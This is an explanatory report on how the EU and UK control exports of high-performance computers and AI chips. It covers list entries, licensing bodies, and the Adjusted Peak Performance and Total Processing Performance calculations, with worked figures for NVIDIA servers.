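# Export controls on high-performance computing hardware in the EU and the UK

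## How export control lists work, and what would count as a special compute rule

Export controls are laws that require a company to get its government's permission before sending certain goods, software or know-how abroad. The European Union and the United Kingdom control powerful computers, and the chips inside them, through the same lists that cover machine tools, lasers and nuclear equipment. Officials write a technical description of each sensitive item, and an exporter needs a licence for any product that fits one. The United States keeps a similar list but has added separate rules for computing power used for artificial intelligence (AI), and some of those rules still apply to a chip after a foreign data centre has installed it.

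Much of the recent rule-making concerns accelerators, chips that do many calculations in parallel. Graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best-known kind; Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) are another. Developers use accelerators to train and run AI models. An AI server combines several accelerators with ordinary processors, memory and fast network links, and operators of large data centres connect thousands of servers to work on a single model. States restrict this hardware because it serves civilian and military buyers equally well. The machines that train a translation model can also train one that picks out targets in satellite images. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the stated aim of the newest American rule is to keep certain foreign actors from using computing power based on US technology to threaten US national security. Mondaq's *The UK Continues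 To Expand Its Controls On Emerging Technologies* (2025) links the recent British and American tightening to concern about China's military modernisation, more firmly for the American measures.

### Dual-use items, lists and licences

The legal term for such hardware is "dual-use". Article 2 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021) defines dual-use items as goods, software and technology that can serve both civil and military purposes, including anything that can be used in making nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or the means of delivering them. "Technology" here means only the information needed to develop, produce or use a product, such as a blueprint, a formula or a manual. Emailing this information abroad counts as an export, and so does describing it over the telephone. For example, an engineer in Dresden exports technology by explaining the design of a listed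 supercomputer to a colleague in Singapore over the phone.

Almost everything would meet that definition, since an army can use a laptop or a lorry. A control list narrows this to the items that need a licence. The EU's common list is Annex I to the Regulation, and its 2025 version filled about 250 pages of the Official Journal. It has ten categories, numbered 0 to 9: nuclear materials, special materials, materials processing, electronics, computers, telecommunications and information security, sensors and lasers, navigation and avionics, marine, and aerospace and propulsion. Chips fall mostly in Category 3 and computers in Category 4.

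The list describes goods by measurements and design features, not brand names, so the exporter has to compare a product's datasheet with the text. AEB's *Explained*, a classification guide from a trade-software company, treats this as a strictly technical check that ignores who the customer is. A computer's status on the list is the same whether the buyer is a children's hospital or an army, though another kind of control may apply to an unlisted computer sold to an army. The list covers second-hand goods as well as new ones. Putting a listed part inside an unlisted product should not avoid the control if the part is the product's "principal element", judged by quantity, value and know-how, and the buyer could feasibly remove it.

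Listed items can still be exported, but the exporter needs a licence, which EU law calls an authorisation. An individual licence covers one exporter and one end-user or consignee, normally for up to two years, and the exporter usually has to supply a statement of what the item is for. A global licence lets one exporter send a type of item to several named users or countries. For a general licence, the authorities publish the conditions, and any exporter who meets them may use it for the items and destinations it names without applying case by case. The UK calls its version an open general licence. When officials decide a case individually, they consider international commitments, sanctions, foreign and security policy, the intended use, and the risk that someone will divert the goods to another buyer.

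Some exports need a licence even though the item is on no list. The rules responsible are catch-all controls, or "end-use controls" in British guidance. Under Article 4 of the European Union's Regulation, an exporter needs a licence for an unlisted item once the authorities have warned that it may be destined for one of three uses:

- weapons of mass destruction, or missiles that could deliver them;
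- a military end-use in a country under an arms embargo, which in the main means building the item into weapons or using it to make them;
- parts for military goods that someone has already exported illegally.

Unlike a list entry, which depends on the item itself, a catch-all control depends on the buyer and the intended use. An exporter who knows of a use covered by a catch-all must report it even if the authority has not warned them, and the authority then decides whether to require a licence. A graphics card far too weak for any list entry can therefore still need a licence if the buyer means to build it into a military drone in an embargoed country.

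### Taking 4A003 apart

Every item on Annex I has an entry number, and the number tells a practised reader a good deal before the text begins. 4A003 is the entry for powerful general-purpose computers:

- 4 is the category, computers.
- A is the group within the category: systems, equipment and components. The other groups are B for test, inspection and production equipment, C for materials, D for software and E for technology.
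- 0 shows the origin of the entry. Numbers from 001 to 099 come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international group of states.
- 03 is a running number.

The first digit after the letter shows where an entry comes from. In 4A101, which covers rugged computers for space launch vehicles and sounding rockets, that digit is 1, for the Missile Technology Control Regime. A 2 stands for the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a 3 for the Australia Group (chemical and biological items), a 4 for the Chemical Weapons Convention and a 9 for national controls. Software for developing or producing a 4A003 computer is under 4D001, and the related know-how is under 4E001.

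The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025) added 500-series entries to Annex I, such as 3A501, which includes advanced chips, and 4A507, which covers computers that contain them. AEB's key to the numbers still labels the range from 501 to 899 as "reserved", which is out of date.

The lettered and numbered paragraphs under each entry number set the actual limits. For instance, 4A003.b covers digital computers whose Adjusted Peak Performance, a weighted count of 64-bit calculations per second, exceeds 70 Weighted TeraFLOPS. Paragraphs a, d, e and f of the same entry read only "Not used", which keeps the other letters in place so that existing references to 4A003.b stay correct. The 500 series has gaps for a different reason. The chip paragraph in 3A501 begins at a.15, and the equipment paragraph 3B501.a begins at 4. The older entry 3B001.a stops at 3,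 so the drafters seem to have continued the numbering of each parent entry to show where the new item belongs.

The US list uses almost the same numbering system. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explains that the first digit is again the category and the letter the group, while the next digit gives the reason for control, with 0 standing for national security. However, the main American entry for AI chips is 3A090 and the European one is 3A501.a.16, so an exporter cannot simply copy a classification number from one list to the other.

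The Wassenaar Arrangement, the source of the 0 in 4A003, is a group of states that agrees common lists of conventional arms and dual-use items. The lists take effect only when member governments write them into their own law, which is why many countries' computer entries look alike. Members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a change. National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026) recounts reports that Russia blocked changes on emerging technologies. The EU uses its 500 series to list items on which Wassenaar members have not agreed.

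### The legal texts, and who grants licences

The EU's basic export control law is the 2021 Regulation, which revised and replaced Regulation 428/2009. It binds exporters in every member state directly. The European Commission replaces the control list in Annex I about once a year through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of ministers objects within two months. Either can extend that period by two more months. The Commission adopted the 2025 list on 8 September of that year, and it came into force on 15 November. The current list, in Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/2288, took effect on 20 November 2026.

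The Commission updates Annex I every year, but Article 17 allows only amendments that conform with commitments the member states or the Union have accepted in the international regimes or by treaty. The Commission cannot add a chip merely because its own officials think the chip dangerous. Under Article 9, each member state can control further items for reasons of public security or human rights. Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026) describes the latest collection of these national lists, from July 2026. Once a list is published, Article 10 allows other member states to require a licence for an item on it, if they have told the exporter of a security or human rights concern about the item's use. An exporter in the EU may therefore have to check national lists as well as Annex I.

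Member states, not the Commission, grant export licences. A company applies to the authority of the member state where it is established, and the licence is valid throughout the EU's customs territory. Because 27 authorities apply the same list, exporters might look for the most lenient one. Each authority must therefore check, before it decides, whether another has refused an essentially identical transaction, and must consult any that has. It may still approve the export, but must then explain its decision to the others and to the Commission.

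Great Britain (England, Scotland and Wales) still uses *Council Regulation (EC) No 428/2009* (2009), which the UK kept in domestic law when it left the EU and which now counts as "assimilated" law. The EU replaced this regulation in 2021, too late for the new version to be kept in the same way. Great Britain therefore has its own Annex I, which looks much like the EU's and uses the same numbering, but which British ministers amend. The Export Control Act 2002 gives ministers their powers. The Export Control Order 2008 lists military goods in Schedule 2 and, in Schedule 3, dual-use items that the UK controls on its own account, under numbers that begin with PL.

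Anyone checking whether Great Britain controls a given chip must therefore read two dual-use lists as they stood on the relevant date. The Export Control Joint Unit's *NTE 2025/30* (2025), a notice to exporters, reports that ministers moved three groups of entries (PL9013, PL9014 and PL9015) from Schedule 3 to the British Annex I with effect from 16 December 2025. The item for advanced integrated circuits became 3A501.a.16. Someone who checked only Schedule 3 the next day would have found no chip entry and might have concluded that the control had been lifted.

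Most exporters start with the UK government's *UK Strategic Export Control List* (2025), a guide that combines the lists. It prints a code, such as [W] for Wassenaar, beneath entries that come from an international regime. It also carries a warning that its text has "no force in law", so the Order and the assimilated Regulation apply in a dispute.

British ministers can also change their lists faster than the Commission can. The Secretary of State made *The Export Control (Amendment) Regulations 2024* on 7 March 2024, and they came into force 25 days later, on 1 April. The EU's 2025 list took 68 days from adoption to entry into force, largely because of the period for objections. British ministers also don't have to wait for an international commitment. The UK lists include further items that reflect the country's own defence and security concerns, according to *UK strategic export controls*,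 the government's general guidance for exporters.

Northern Ireland is part of the UK but follows the EU's list. Under the Protocol on Ireland and Northern Ireland in the Brexit withdrawal agreement, Regulation 2021/821 and its Annex I apply there directly. Changes to the EU list take effect in Northern Ireland on the same day as in the EU, but apply in Great Britain only if UK ministers make matching changes. Controls can therefore differ within the UK. In 2025, the new EU entries applied in Northern Ireland from 15 November, while the British ones applied from 16 December.

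The Export Control Joint Unit, in the Department for Business and Trade, decides licence applications from both Great Britain and Northern Ireland. HM Revenue and Customs, the tax and customs authority, investigates breaches. These are crimes with a maximum sentence of ten years in prison, according to an overview of the law on Mondaq.

### Three kinds of control on computing power

Export control lists work the same way for chips, carbon fibres and toxins. People interested in AI usually want to know whether a state has gone further and made a special rule for computing power. The answer depends on what counts as special, which could mean three things.

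A general list entry measures computing power without regard to AI. An AI-specific list entry is also part of a general dual-use list, but its drafters set the technical limits to catch AI chips. An AI compute regime is a set of rules for AI computing power that go beyond a list entry, for example by covering who owns the hardware, how much they hold, which data centre houses it or who uses it remotely.

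One can classify a rule by asking what it measures, where it sits in the law, and whether it covers more than the item itself. The table answers these questions for one example of each kind of rule. The American example is Section 744.24 of the US export regulations, in force since 19 November 2026, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes it.

| | 4A003.b (EU) | 3A501.a.16 (EU) | Section 744.24 (US) |
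|---|---|---|---|
| What does it measure? | 64-bit calculations per second in a computer | Peak calculations per second on one chip, multiplied by their bit length | The total computing power that a data centre offers to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or certain other places |
| Where does it sit? | A line in Annex I | A line in Annex I | A separate end-use rule, outside the US list |
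| Does it reach beyond the item? | No | No | Yes: to the data centre, its customers, the quantity of computing power and remote use |
| Kind of control | General list entry | AI-specific list entry | AI compute regime |

Neither European entry mentions AI, so the difference between them lies in how they measure performance. Adjusted Peak Performance counts only arithmetic on numbers of 64 bits or more, the precision that scientific simulation often needs, and a processor that cannot do such arithmetic scores zero. Neural networks can use much shorter numbers. The newer measure, Total Processing Performance (TPP), includes calculations at 8 or 16 bits, and entry 3A501.a.16 covers chips with a TPP of 6,000 or more. A chip built only for AI could therefore far exceed the TPP threshold while scoring zero on Adjusted Peak Performance.

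Searching the list for terms that sound like AI would mislead a reader. Category 4 has an entry for "neural computers", 4A004.b, which belongs to the Wassenaar series rather than the new one. It describes devices designed to mimic neurons, with hardware that can itself modulate the weights and number of the connections between components. This hardly fits an ordinary accelerator, which stores a network's weights as numbers in memory.

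Where a rule sits in the law shows who could make it and what it could contain. Article 17 lets the Commission amend the lists of items and change which items and destinations the EU's general licences cover. On that wording, the Commission could add any number of chips to Annex I, given the right commitments from the member states, but it could not require data centre owners to vet customers. To impose that duty, Parliament and the Council would have to amend the Regulation itself. By the same reasoning, an AI compute regime in Great Britain would most likely appear as a new article in the Order or as a new Act, so a search of Annex I would not find it.

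Reach is the hardest test to apply, because ordinary licensing already takes some account of people and purposes. Officials considering an application to export a listed chip ask who the end-user is and may refuse because of the answer, and catch-all controls depend entirely on end use. Neither amounts to a compute regime, because licensing checks arise only when someone wants to export a particular item, and catch-all controls do not refer to computing power. The American rule, by contrast, creates duties even when there is no new export. If a foreign data centre installed its chips lawfully and later starts to sell more than 12 million TPP of computing power to a Chinese company, the change requires authorisation from BIS. That total equals 2,000 chips at the EU's limit of 6,000 TPP each, and it can be spread over several linked data centres. No European entry adds up computing power in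 this way, because each applies only to the item being exported.

The newest EU addition is another AI-specific list entry rather than a regime, although its mention of data centres makes it a borderline case. Since 20 November 2026, Annex I has also covered chips with a TPP from 1,600 up to 6,000 if their performance per square millimetre is high enough, and a note limits this band to items designed for data centres. The note concerns what the manufacturer designed the chip for. It puts no duty on the data centre, does not cap how many chips a buyer may hold, and does not restrict who may rent them.

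A state can have all three kinds of control at once, as the United States does, or only some of them. The common claim that "the UK has no bespoke compute control" can therefore mean two different things. If "bespoke control" means an AI-specific list entry, the claim is about the contents of two lists on a given date, and one entry with limits drawn for AI chips is enough to refute it. If it means an AI compute regime, such an entry would not refute the claim, but a British rule on data centres, quantities, owners or remote access would. The lack of a UK rule like Section 744.24 does not show whether the UK's lists contain an AI-specific entry.

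Confusing the two readings can cause practical problems. An exporter in Manchester who hears that there is no special British regime for compute may conclude that the control list has no entry for it either, ship a listed server without a licence, and commit a crime. A minister who hears that AI chips are on the list may think the UK controls AI computing power in general, and so believe that the law stops a foreign company from renting chips in a data centre abroad when it could not import them.

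## Adjusted Peak Performance, the general measure in Category 4

Until the EU and the UK added their 500-series entries, 4A003 was the only hardware entry in Category 4 that depended on how fast a computer calculates. Other entries cover, for example, computers built to withstand extreme temperatures or radiation (4A001), equipment for delivering or controlling intrusion software (4A005), and computers related to rockets (4A101 and 4A102). Entry 4A003 uses Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), a measure that the Wassenaar states adopted in 2005 to identify scientific supercomputers. Some AI servers far exceed its APP limit, but others that are faster at AI work have an APP close to zero.

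### What the computer entries cover

The limit of 70 Weighted TeraFLOPS (WT) in 4A003.b applies to complete computers. In the European Union (2025) text of Annex I, two other paragraphs make it harder to buy a supercomputer in pieces. The first, 4A003.c, covers electronic assemblies, such as processor boards, specially designed to combine processors into a machine above 70 WT. It applies to boards shipped on their own, even if each is below the limit. A 20 WT board made to work with seven others would be listed, but not if the largest machine in its product family reached only 60 WT.

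Paragraph 4A003.g covers equipment that connects whole computers through external links carrying more than 2 gigabytes per second in one direction. That is slow for AI hardware. NVIDIA gives a speed of 900 gigabytes per second for NVLink, which connects its H100 GPUs. The exceptions therefore matter more than the threshold. They are internal connections such as backplanes and buses, passive equipment, and the usual interfaces to a shared network, for which the text cites the IEEE 802 standards that include Ethernet.

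Entry 4A004 has no speed threshold. Besides the "neural computers" discussed above, it lists "optical computers" and "systolic array computers". It defines a systolic array computer as one whose user can control the flow and modification of data at the level of individual logic gates. This probably doesn't cover Google's TPUs, which are AI chips built around systolic arrays, grids of arithmetic units that pass numbers to their neighbours. A TPU's user writes programs and cannot rearrange its gates. An optical computer must do its logic with optical devices, so an ordinary chip that sends its results down a glass fibre doesn't qualify.

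The performance limit is lower for software and technology than for computers themselves. Entry 4D001.b covers software specially designed for developing or producing computers above 24 WT, and 4E001.b covers the technology for doing so. A company could export a 40 WT computer without a licence under 4A003, but it would need one to email the production drawings to the same customer. Instructions for using the computer would not be controlled, because 4E001 covers technology for "use" only where the equipment or software is itself on the list.

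### Computers built into other equipment

Note 2 to 4A003 gives a computer inside a larger machine the same control status as that machine, provided that the machine needs the computer in order to work and the computer is not the machine's "principal element". For example, an exporter needs no licence under 4A003 for an airline flight simulator containing an 80 WT computer if the simulator is unlisted and the computer accounts for a modest share of the simulator's value and know-how. If the computer were the principal element, Note 2 would not apply and the computer would be assessed on its own.

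The note does not extend this treatment to technology, which stays under 4E, so the design documents for the simulator's computer could need a licence even when the simulator does not. Signal processing or image enhancement equipment that is specially designed for another product, and does only what that product requires, takes that product's status even when it is the principal element. Exporters of computers for telecommunications equipment have to consult Category 5 instead.

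### The formula

APP is a weighted sum over all the processors that count as part of one computer:

APP = W₁ × R₁ + W₂ × R₂ + … + Wₙ × Rₙ

R is the highest rate at which a processor can add and multiply floating-point numbers of 64 bits or more, in trillions of operations per second (teraFLOPS). Computers store floating-point numbers in a form of scientific notation, and 64 bits give about 16 significant digits. To find R, the exporter multiplies the operations per clock cycle by the clock frequency. The weight W is 0.9 for a "vector processor" and 0.3 for any other processor.

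The Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) calculates the APP of a small server of that period. Each of the server's four processor cores runs at 2.6 gigahertz and completes two 64-bit operations per cycle, so R is 0.0052 teraFLOPS. Multiplying R by 0.3 and then by four gives an APP of 0.00624 WT.

Several notes define what counts towards R. A combined multiply-and-add instruction counts as two operations. The rate is the theoretical maximum, regardless of the speed real programs reach, and if the manufacturer claims in a brochure that two units can work at the same time, the exporter must assume that they do. Processors that only run a disk, a network connection or a screen are excluded, but a graphics chip that performs 64-bit calculations for the user's programs counts. One note sets R to zero for processors without 64-bit arithmetic,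 which is why they receive the zero score mentioned earlier.

The choice of weight can triple the result, and which weight applies to GPUs is open to argument. Note 7 defines a vector processor as one with built-in instructions for calculating on whole rows of 64-bit numbers at once, at least two vector units, and at least eight vector registers that each hold at least 64 numbers. NVIDIA's GPUs apply one instruction to many numbers at a time, but in groups of 32, half the length that the note requires, which favours the lower weight of 0.3. The Bureau of Industry and Security also used 0.3 for an imaginary future server with a 64-engine coprocessor, a design much like a GPU server. This is weak evidence for GPUs, however, because the example simply assumes that the coprocessor has no vector capability.

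### Which processors count together

An AI data centre may contain thousands of servers, so its Adjusted Peak Performance depends heavily on which processors count as one computer. Under Note 5, exporters do not add up the performance of processors joined by a local area network, a wide area network, shared input/output connections or any link implemented in software. Under Note 6, they must add up the performance of processors that work simultaneously and share memory, if the combination includes processors specially designed to enhance performance by aggregation. Processors share memory if any of them can reach any memory location in the system through hardware alone.

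The American guide doesn't bind European authorities, but it shows how officials who helped to introduce the measure read these notes. Connecting machines by Ethernet, InfiniBand (a faster network common in supercomputing) or PCI (the standard slot for expansion cards) does not require adding their performance together, so a cluster built on these connections has the APP of its fastest single machine. For example, the SGI Altix 4700 has up to 10,240 processors in 20 groups of 512, with shared memory within each group and InfiniBand and Ethernet between groups. Its APP is 0.983 WT whether the customer buys one group or all 20.

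Some of the guide's other results may no longer hold in Europe. The 2006 American notes also required exporters to add up processors with separate memories if specially designed hardware connected them. The guide rates the Cray XT3, a supercomputer with its own network, at 6.39 WT with 4,096 processors, apparently using this rule. The current EU and British notes contain only the shared-memory test, under which such a machine could score much lower.

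For AI hardware, APP therefore does not reflect quantity. NVIDIA describes its data-centre networks as making thousands of GPUs work as one "distributed computing engine". On the guide's reading, though, a thousand servers joined by InfiniBand are still a thousand separate computers, each with the same APP it would have alone.

GPUs inside a single server are usually counted together. NVLink lets one GPU read another's memory directly, which appears to meet the shared-memory test, so the calculations below add up all eight GPUs. Adding them up can decide whether a server exceeds the 70 WT threshold. A single H100 is below 70 WT at either weight, and on the guide's reading, eight H100 cards in ordinary expansion slots, with no NVLink between them, might each count separately.

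### Working out the APP of AI servers

For a server with eight H100s, NVIDIA (2024) gives up to 535 teraFLOPS of 64-bit computing. Multiplying by 0.3 gives 160.5 WT, and by 0.9, 481.5 WT. That figure of 535 relies on tensor cores, units specialised for multiplying grids of numbers. Without them, each GPU reaches 34 teraFLOPS and all eight reach 272, which gives 81.6 or 244.8 WT. The American guide tells exporters to use whichever mode gives the highest score, but all four results here are above 70 WT, so 4A003.b covers the server if the GPUs count together.

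The next table repeats the calculation for newer NVIDIA servers and for a TPU-style chip that has hardware only for shorter numbers. It counts only the accelerators. The last column gives the peak rate in petaFLOPS (thousands of teraFLOPS) for 8-bit arithmetic, which is common in AI.

| Eight accelerators | 64-bit teraFLOPS | APP at W = 0.3 | APP at W = 0.9 | Above 70 WT? | 8-bit petaFLOPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
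| H100 | 535 | 160.5 | 481.5 | Yes | 16 |
| B200 | 296 | 88.8 | 266.4 | Yes | 36 |
| B300 | 10 | 3 | 9 | No | 36 |
| Rubin (preliminary figures) | 265 | 79.5 | 238.5 | Yes | 140 |
| TPU-type chip | 0 | 0 | 0 | No | Any value |

The B300 server has more than twice the 8-bit speed of the H100 server but about one fiftieth of its APP. Even at the higher weight, it stays below the 24 WT limit for software and technology. The server's ordinary processors would add to its score, but to take it past 70 WT they would need to supply more than 200 teraFLOPS of 64-bit arithmetic, as much as six H100s deliver without their tensor cores. Any normal pair of server processors supplies far less.

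Only the ordinary processors in the TPU-type machine contribute to its APP. The accelerators add nothing at either weight, however many the machine contains.

The notes do not address whether 64-bit arithmetic emulated in software counts towards the APP. The question arises with Rubin, NVIDIA's newest design in the table. Its 64-bit hardware reaches 265 teraFLOPS for eight GPUs, but NVIDIA also advertises 1,600 teraFLOPS for 64-bit matrix multiplication by emulation, in which software builds each 64-bit calculation out of many lower-precision ones. Counting the emulated rate would raise the APP from 79.5 to 480 WT at the lower weight. The American guide supports both readings. It says the rating should be "independent of software", which suggests excluding emulation, but it also counts 64-bit arithmetic on reprogrammable chips, whose functions are not fixed at the factory, and elsewhere says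 that what matters is the rate at which the programmer gets results. Rubin exceeds the limit on either reading, but a chip with fast emulation and little or no 64-bit hardware could have an APP close to zero if emulation is excluded and above 70 WT if it is counted.

### Why a 64-bit measure misses AI hardware

A weather model or a simulation of an explosion advances in millions of small steps, and each step starts from the rounded result of the one before. Rounding errors can build up until the answer is wrong, so scientists use long numbers. A neural network tolerates much more rounding. Training adjusts billions of weights by small amounts, many of the errors cancel out, and later adjustments can correct others. Developers can therefore use short numbers for most of the work and get more calculations from the same chip.

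Chip designers have limited area and power to allocate, and a 64-bit multiplier uses far more of both than an 8-bit one. The change from the B200 to the B300 is an example of a manufacturer favouring AI. On NVIDIA's figures for eight GPUs, 64-bit performance fell from 296 teraFLOPS to 10, while the 8-bit rate stayed the same and the 4-bit rate rose from 72 to 108 petaFLOPS. Lockwood writes in technical notes on the B300 that it has "essentially no FP64 performance" (FP64 is 64-bit floating point), and calls it a part optimised for inference, the running of already trained models. NVIDIA therefore has an ordinary commercial reason for the change, and a company's best AI product can drop below the limit even if the company is not trying to avoid export controls.

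Lowering the limit would not solve the problem. The limit would have to fall below 3 WT to catch the B300 server by its GPUs at the lower weight, and at about that level it would probably start to catch ordinary servers without accelerators. The TPU-type chip would score zero whatever the limit, so only a measure that counts shorter numbers, such as the TPP used in entry 4A507, can catch it.

Despite these limitations, APP remains useful for its original purpose. The Bureau of Industry and Security wanted a single number for each machine that exporters could calculate from published specifications and governments could audit. The applications that concerned officials in 2006 needed fast 64-bit arithmetic. APP still ranks machines reasonably well for that kind of work, and it correctly shows that a B300 server would be a poor purchase for a laboratory that needs 64-bit simulations.

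### How the limit reached 70 WT

APP replaced an older measure, Composite Theoretical Performance, which American officials had used since 1991. By the early 2000s the older measure overrated machines built from mass-market processors relative to vector supercomputers, and calculating it could require a manufacturer's confidential design details. The United States and Japan proposed the new formula. Wassenaar members agreed to it in December 2005, and the United States put it into force on 24 April 2006, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006).

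A fixed limit becomes stricter as computers improve, because more ordinary machines exceed it every year. In the 2006 guide, a Cray X1E supercomputer with 1,024 processors scores 16.6 WT. A single H100 now scores about 20 WT, even at the lower weight. Wassenaar members have therefore raised the limit several times. The Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016) records one increase, agreed in December 2015. An earlier German-language version of the EU entry, on the Austrian Parliament's website, sets the limit at 16 WT. The limit later rose to 29 WT, the figure in the Wassenaar list for 2019–2020. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Summary of Changes* (2021) records the decision to raise it from 29 to 70 WT in the list of 22 December 2021.

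That last increase would matter for a single H100, which at the higher weight scores about 60 WT, above the old limit and below the new one. The eight GPUs of a B300 server score 3 or 9 WT, depending on the weight, and would also have been below the 16 WT limit.

Wassenaar raised the limits for know-how separately, from 15 to 24 WT, in its list of December 2022. *Summary of Amendments to Regulation (EU) 2021/821 for 2023* (2023), a change note from ISP, the Swedish export control agency, shows that the EU followed in its 2023 update. The note lists no change to 4A003.b, so the EU must already have adopted the 70 WT limit for computers.

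Great Britain uses the same thresholds, formula and weights as the EU. The UK government's *UK Export Control List 2025* (2025), dated 16 December 2025, sets 70 WT in 4A003.b and 24 WT in 4D001 and 4E001. Baker McKenzie's *EU and UK Update Their Respective Dual-Use Export Control Lists* (2025) gives the Export Control (Amendment) (No. 2) Regulations 2025 as the legal basis for that update. One small difference is that the British 4D001.a also covers software for developing or producing the intrusion equipment in 4A005. The National Law Review's account of the EU's November 2026 update mentions no change to APP.

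Exporters still have to calculate APP for computers that contain no AI chip, and sanctions on Russia apply much lower limits to computers. Manufacturers often calculate APP values for exporters. AMD (2026), for example, publishes them for its EPYC server processors, going back to the 7001 series.

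## Total Processing Performance, the measure for AI chips

The B300 server has a low APP, but an exporter still needs a licence to send it out of the EU. Each of its eight GPUs has a Total Processing Performance (TPP) of about 54,000, nine times the limit the EU adopted in 2025.

### Where the limit sits

The chip entry in Category 3, 3A501.a.16, sets the limit of 6,000. Entry 4A507, in Category 4, covers computers, electronic assemblies and components that contain one or more of the listed chips. The *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) shows both entries as new that year.

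The computer entry, 4A507, has no performance limit of its own. It refers to the chip limit in 3A501.a.16, so a change to that limit also changes which servers are controlled.

One listed chip is enough to meet the test, so a desktop computer with a single H100 has the same status as a server with eight. A graphics card with a listed chip is an electronic assembly, so it needs a licence just as the bare chip does. However, a cabinet with a hundred chips of 5,000 TPP each would have been outside 4A507 when the entry first applied, even though its total TPP was 500,000. An empty server chassis is also outside 4A507, but the exporter would still need a licence for listed chips sent separately.

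The only note to 4A507 in the 2025 European Union text says that the entry includes digital and hybrid computers. 4A507 has no equivalent of the note in 4A003 that lets a built-in computer take the status of the machine that contains it. A hospital scanner is not a computer, so a listed chip inside one would matter mainly under the general rule on principal elements.

Entry 4D001.a covers software specially designed for developing or producing 4A507 equipment, and 4E001.a covers technology for developing, producing or using it. Neither entry sets a separate performance threshold for this equipment. Production drawings for a B300 server are therefore on the list, even though the server is well below 24 WT, the level at which APP starts to matter for technology. The ordinary programs that people run on such a server are not on the list, because 4D001.a does not cover software for "use".

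### Calculating TPP

The formula is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third (D = A × B + C). Running a neural network consists largely of repeating this step for every weight. Manufacturers count it as two operations on their data sheets, which is why the formula includes a factor of 2. An exporter can therefore usually calculate Total Processing Performance without MacTOPS, by multiplying the advertised rate by the bit length.

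NVIDIA advertises a rate of 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second for the server version of its H100. Multiplying that rate by the bit length, 8, gives a TPP of 15,832.

Multiplying by bit length keeps the measure roughly the same for long and short numbers, because chips often double their speed when the numbers halve in length. NVIDIA's A100 reaches 312 teraFLOPS at 16 bits and 624 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, and its TPP is 4,992 either way. Where the results differ, the exporter must use the highest. The B300 scores 36,000 at 8 bits and 54,000 at 4 bits, so its TPP is 54,000.

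The technical notes settle several other points:

- The bit length is that of the longest number going into the multiplication. Many chips multiply 8-bit numbers and keep the running total in 32 bits, and these operations count as 8-bit. If a chip multiplies a 4-bit weight by a 16-bit input, the operation counts as 16-bit.
- A chip with several processing units gets the sum of their scores. A laptop processor that combines a graphics unit with a separate neural unit has to include both.
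- As with APP, the rate is the theoretical maximum, and the exporter must assume the highest value that the manufacturer claims.
- Where a chip can process both "sparse" and "dense" matrices, only the dense rate counts.

The last rule is the easiest to get wrong. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and a sparse one contains many zeros. Some chips can skip multiplications by zero when the zeros follow a set pattern, and manufacturers often advertise the resulting speed, which is typically double the dense rate. NVIDIA advertises the RTX 5090, a gaming card, as having 3,352 "AI TOPS", a figure for 4-bit numbers with sparsity. TPP uses the dense rate, which is 1,676, and multiplying that by 4 gives 6,704. An exporter who mistook the advertised figure for a dense 8-bit rate would get 26,816, four times the correct value.

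TPP avoids some of APP's problems. It has no separate weight for vector processors, and because each chip gets its own score, nobody has to decide which processors share memory.

### An error in the official example

The EU's technical notes illustrate the 6,000 limit with two hypothetical chips. One performs 750 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, and 750 × 8 is 6,000. The other performs 300 teraFLOPS at 16 bits, but 300 × 16 is 4,800, so the 300 should be 375.

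The mistake probably came from the American text, where the limit is 4,800. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) includes the full US entry for AI chips, 3A090. The entry's technical note has nearly the same sentence as the European one, but its figures are 600 trillion operations at 8 bits and 300 teraFLOPS at 16 bits, and both correctly give 4,800. The surrounding definitions match the European ones almost word for word. A drafter seems to have raised the 8-bit figure to suit the higher European limit and forgotten to raise the 16-bit one.

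The error affects chips between 300 and 375 teraFLOPS at 16 bits, including two of NVIDIA's best-known products, the A100 (312) and the RTX 4090 gaming card (about 330). Under the formula, both chips fall below a TPP of 6,000, but a reader who trusted the example would conclude that they reach it. The formula should prevail, because the entry sets the limit at 6,000 and the example only illustrates it. Still, an exporter of A100s in early 2026 had good reason to ask the national authority.

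Neither National Law Review (2026) nor AEB's *Check your material master* (2026) reports a correction in its account of the November 2026 list. The question no longer matters for the A100, because the new list covers that chip in another way.

### Performance density and the 2026 band

The Commission announced the 2026 update on 14 September, about two months before it took effect. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* lists more advanced computing chips and electronic assemblies among the additions. The new band covers data-centre items with a TPP from 1,600 to below 6,000, but only if their performance density is at least 5.92.

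Performance density is TPP divided by the "applicable die area" in square millimetres. A die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuits, and a finished chip may contain several. According to National Law Review, the area includes only logic dies made with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind that leading factories use. This excludes memory dies stacked beside the processor. It also excludes silicon from older production lines, which a designer might otherwise add cheaply to lower the density.

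A density test makes it harder to avoid the limit by dividing a large chip into small ones. Suppose a manufacturer cut the H100's design into four equal chips. Each would have a TPP of about 3,960, which is below 6,000, but its density would still be about 19 because performance and area would shrink by the same proportion. All four would therefore be in the new band. To escape it, the manufacturer would have to cut the design into ten chips, each with a TPP of 1,583, just under the floor of 1,600. Ten small chips need far more external wiring than one large chip, and much of the data that would have moved within the large chip would have to travel over slower links.

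In practice, the density test also limits the TPP a data-centre chip can have without a licence. Today's chipmaking machines can print a die of at most about 858 square millimetres in one exposure. At a density just below 5.92, a die of that size has a TPP of about 5,080. To get closer to 6,000, a designer would have to put more than one large die in the package, at considerable cost.

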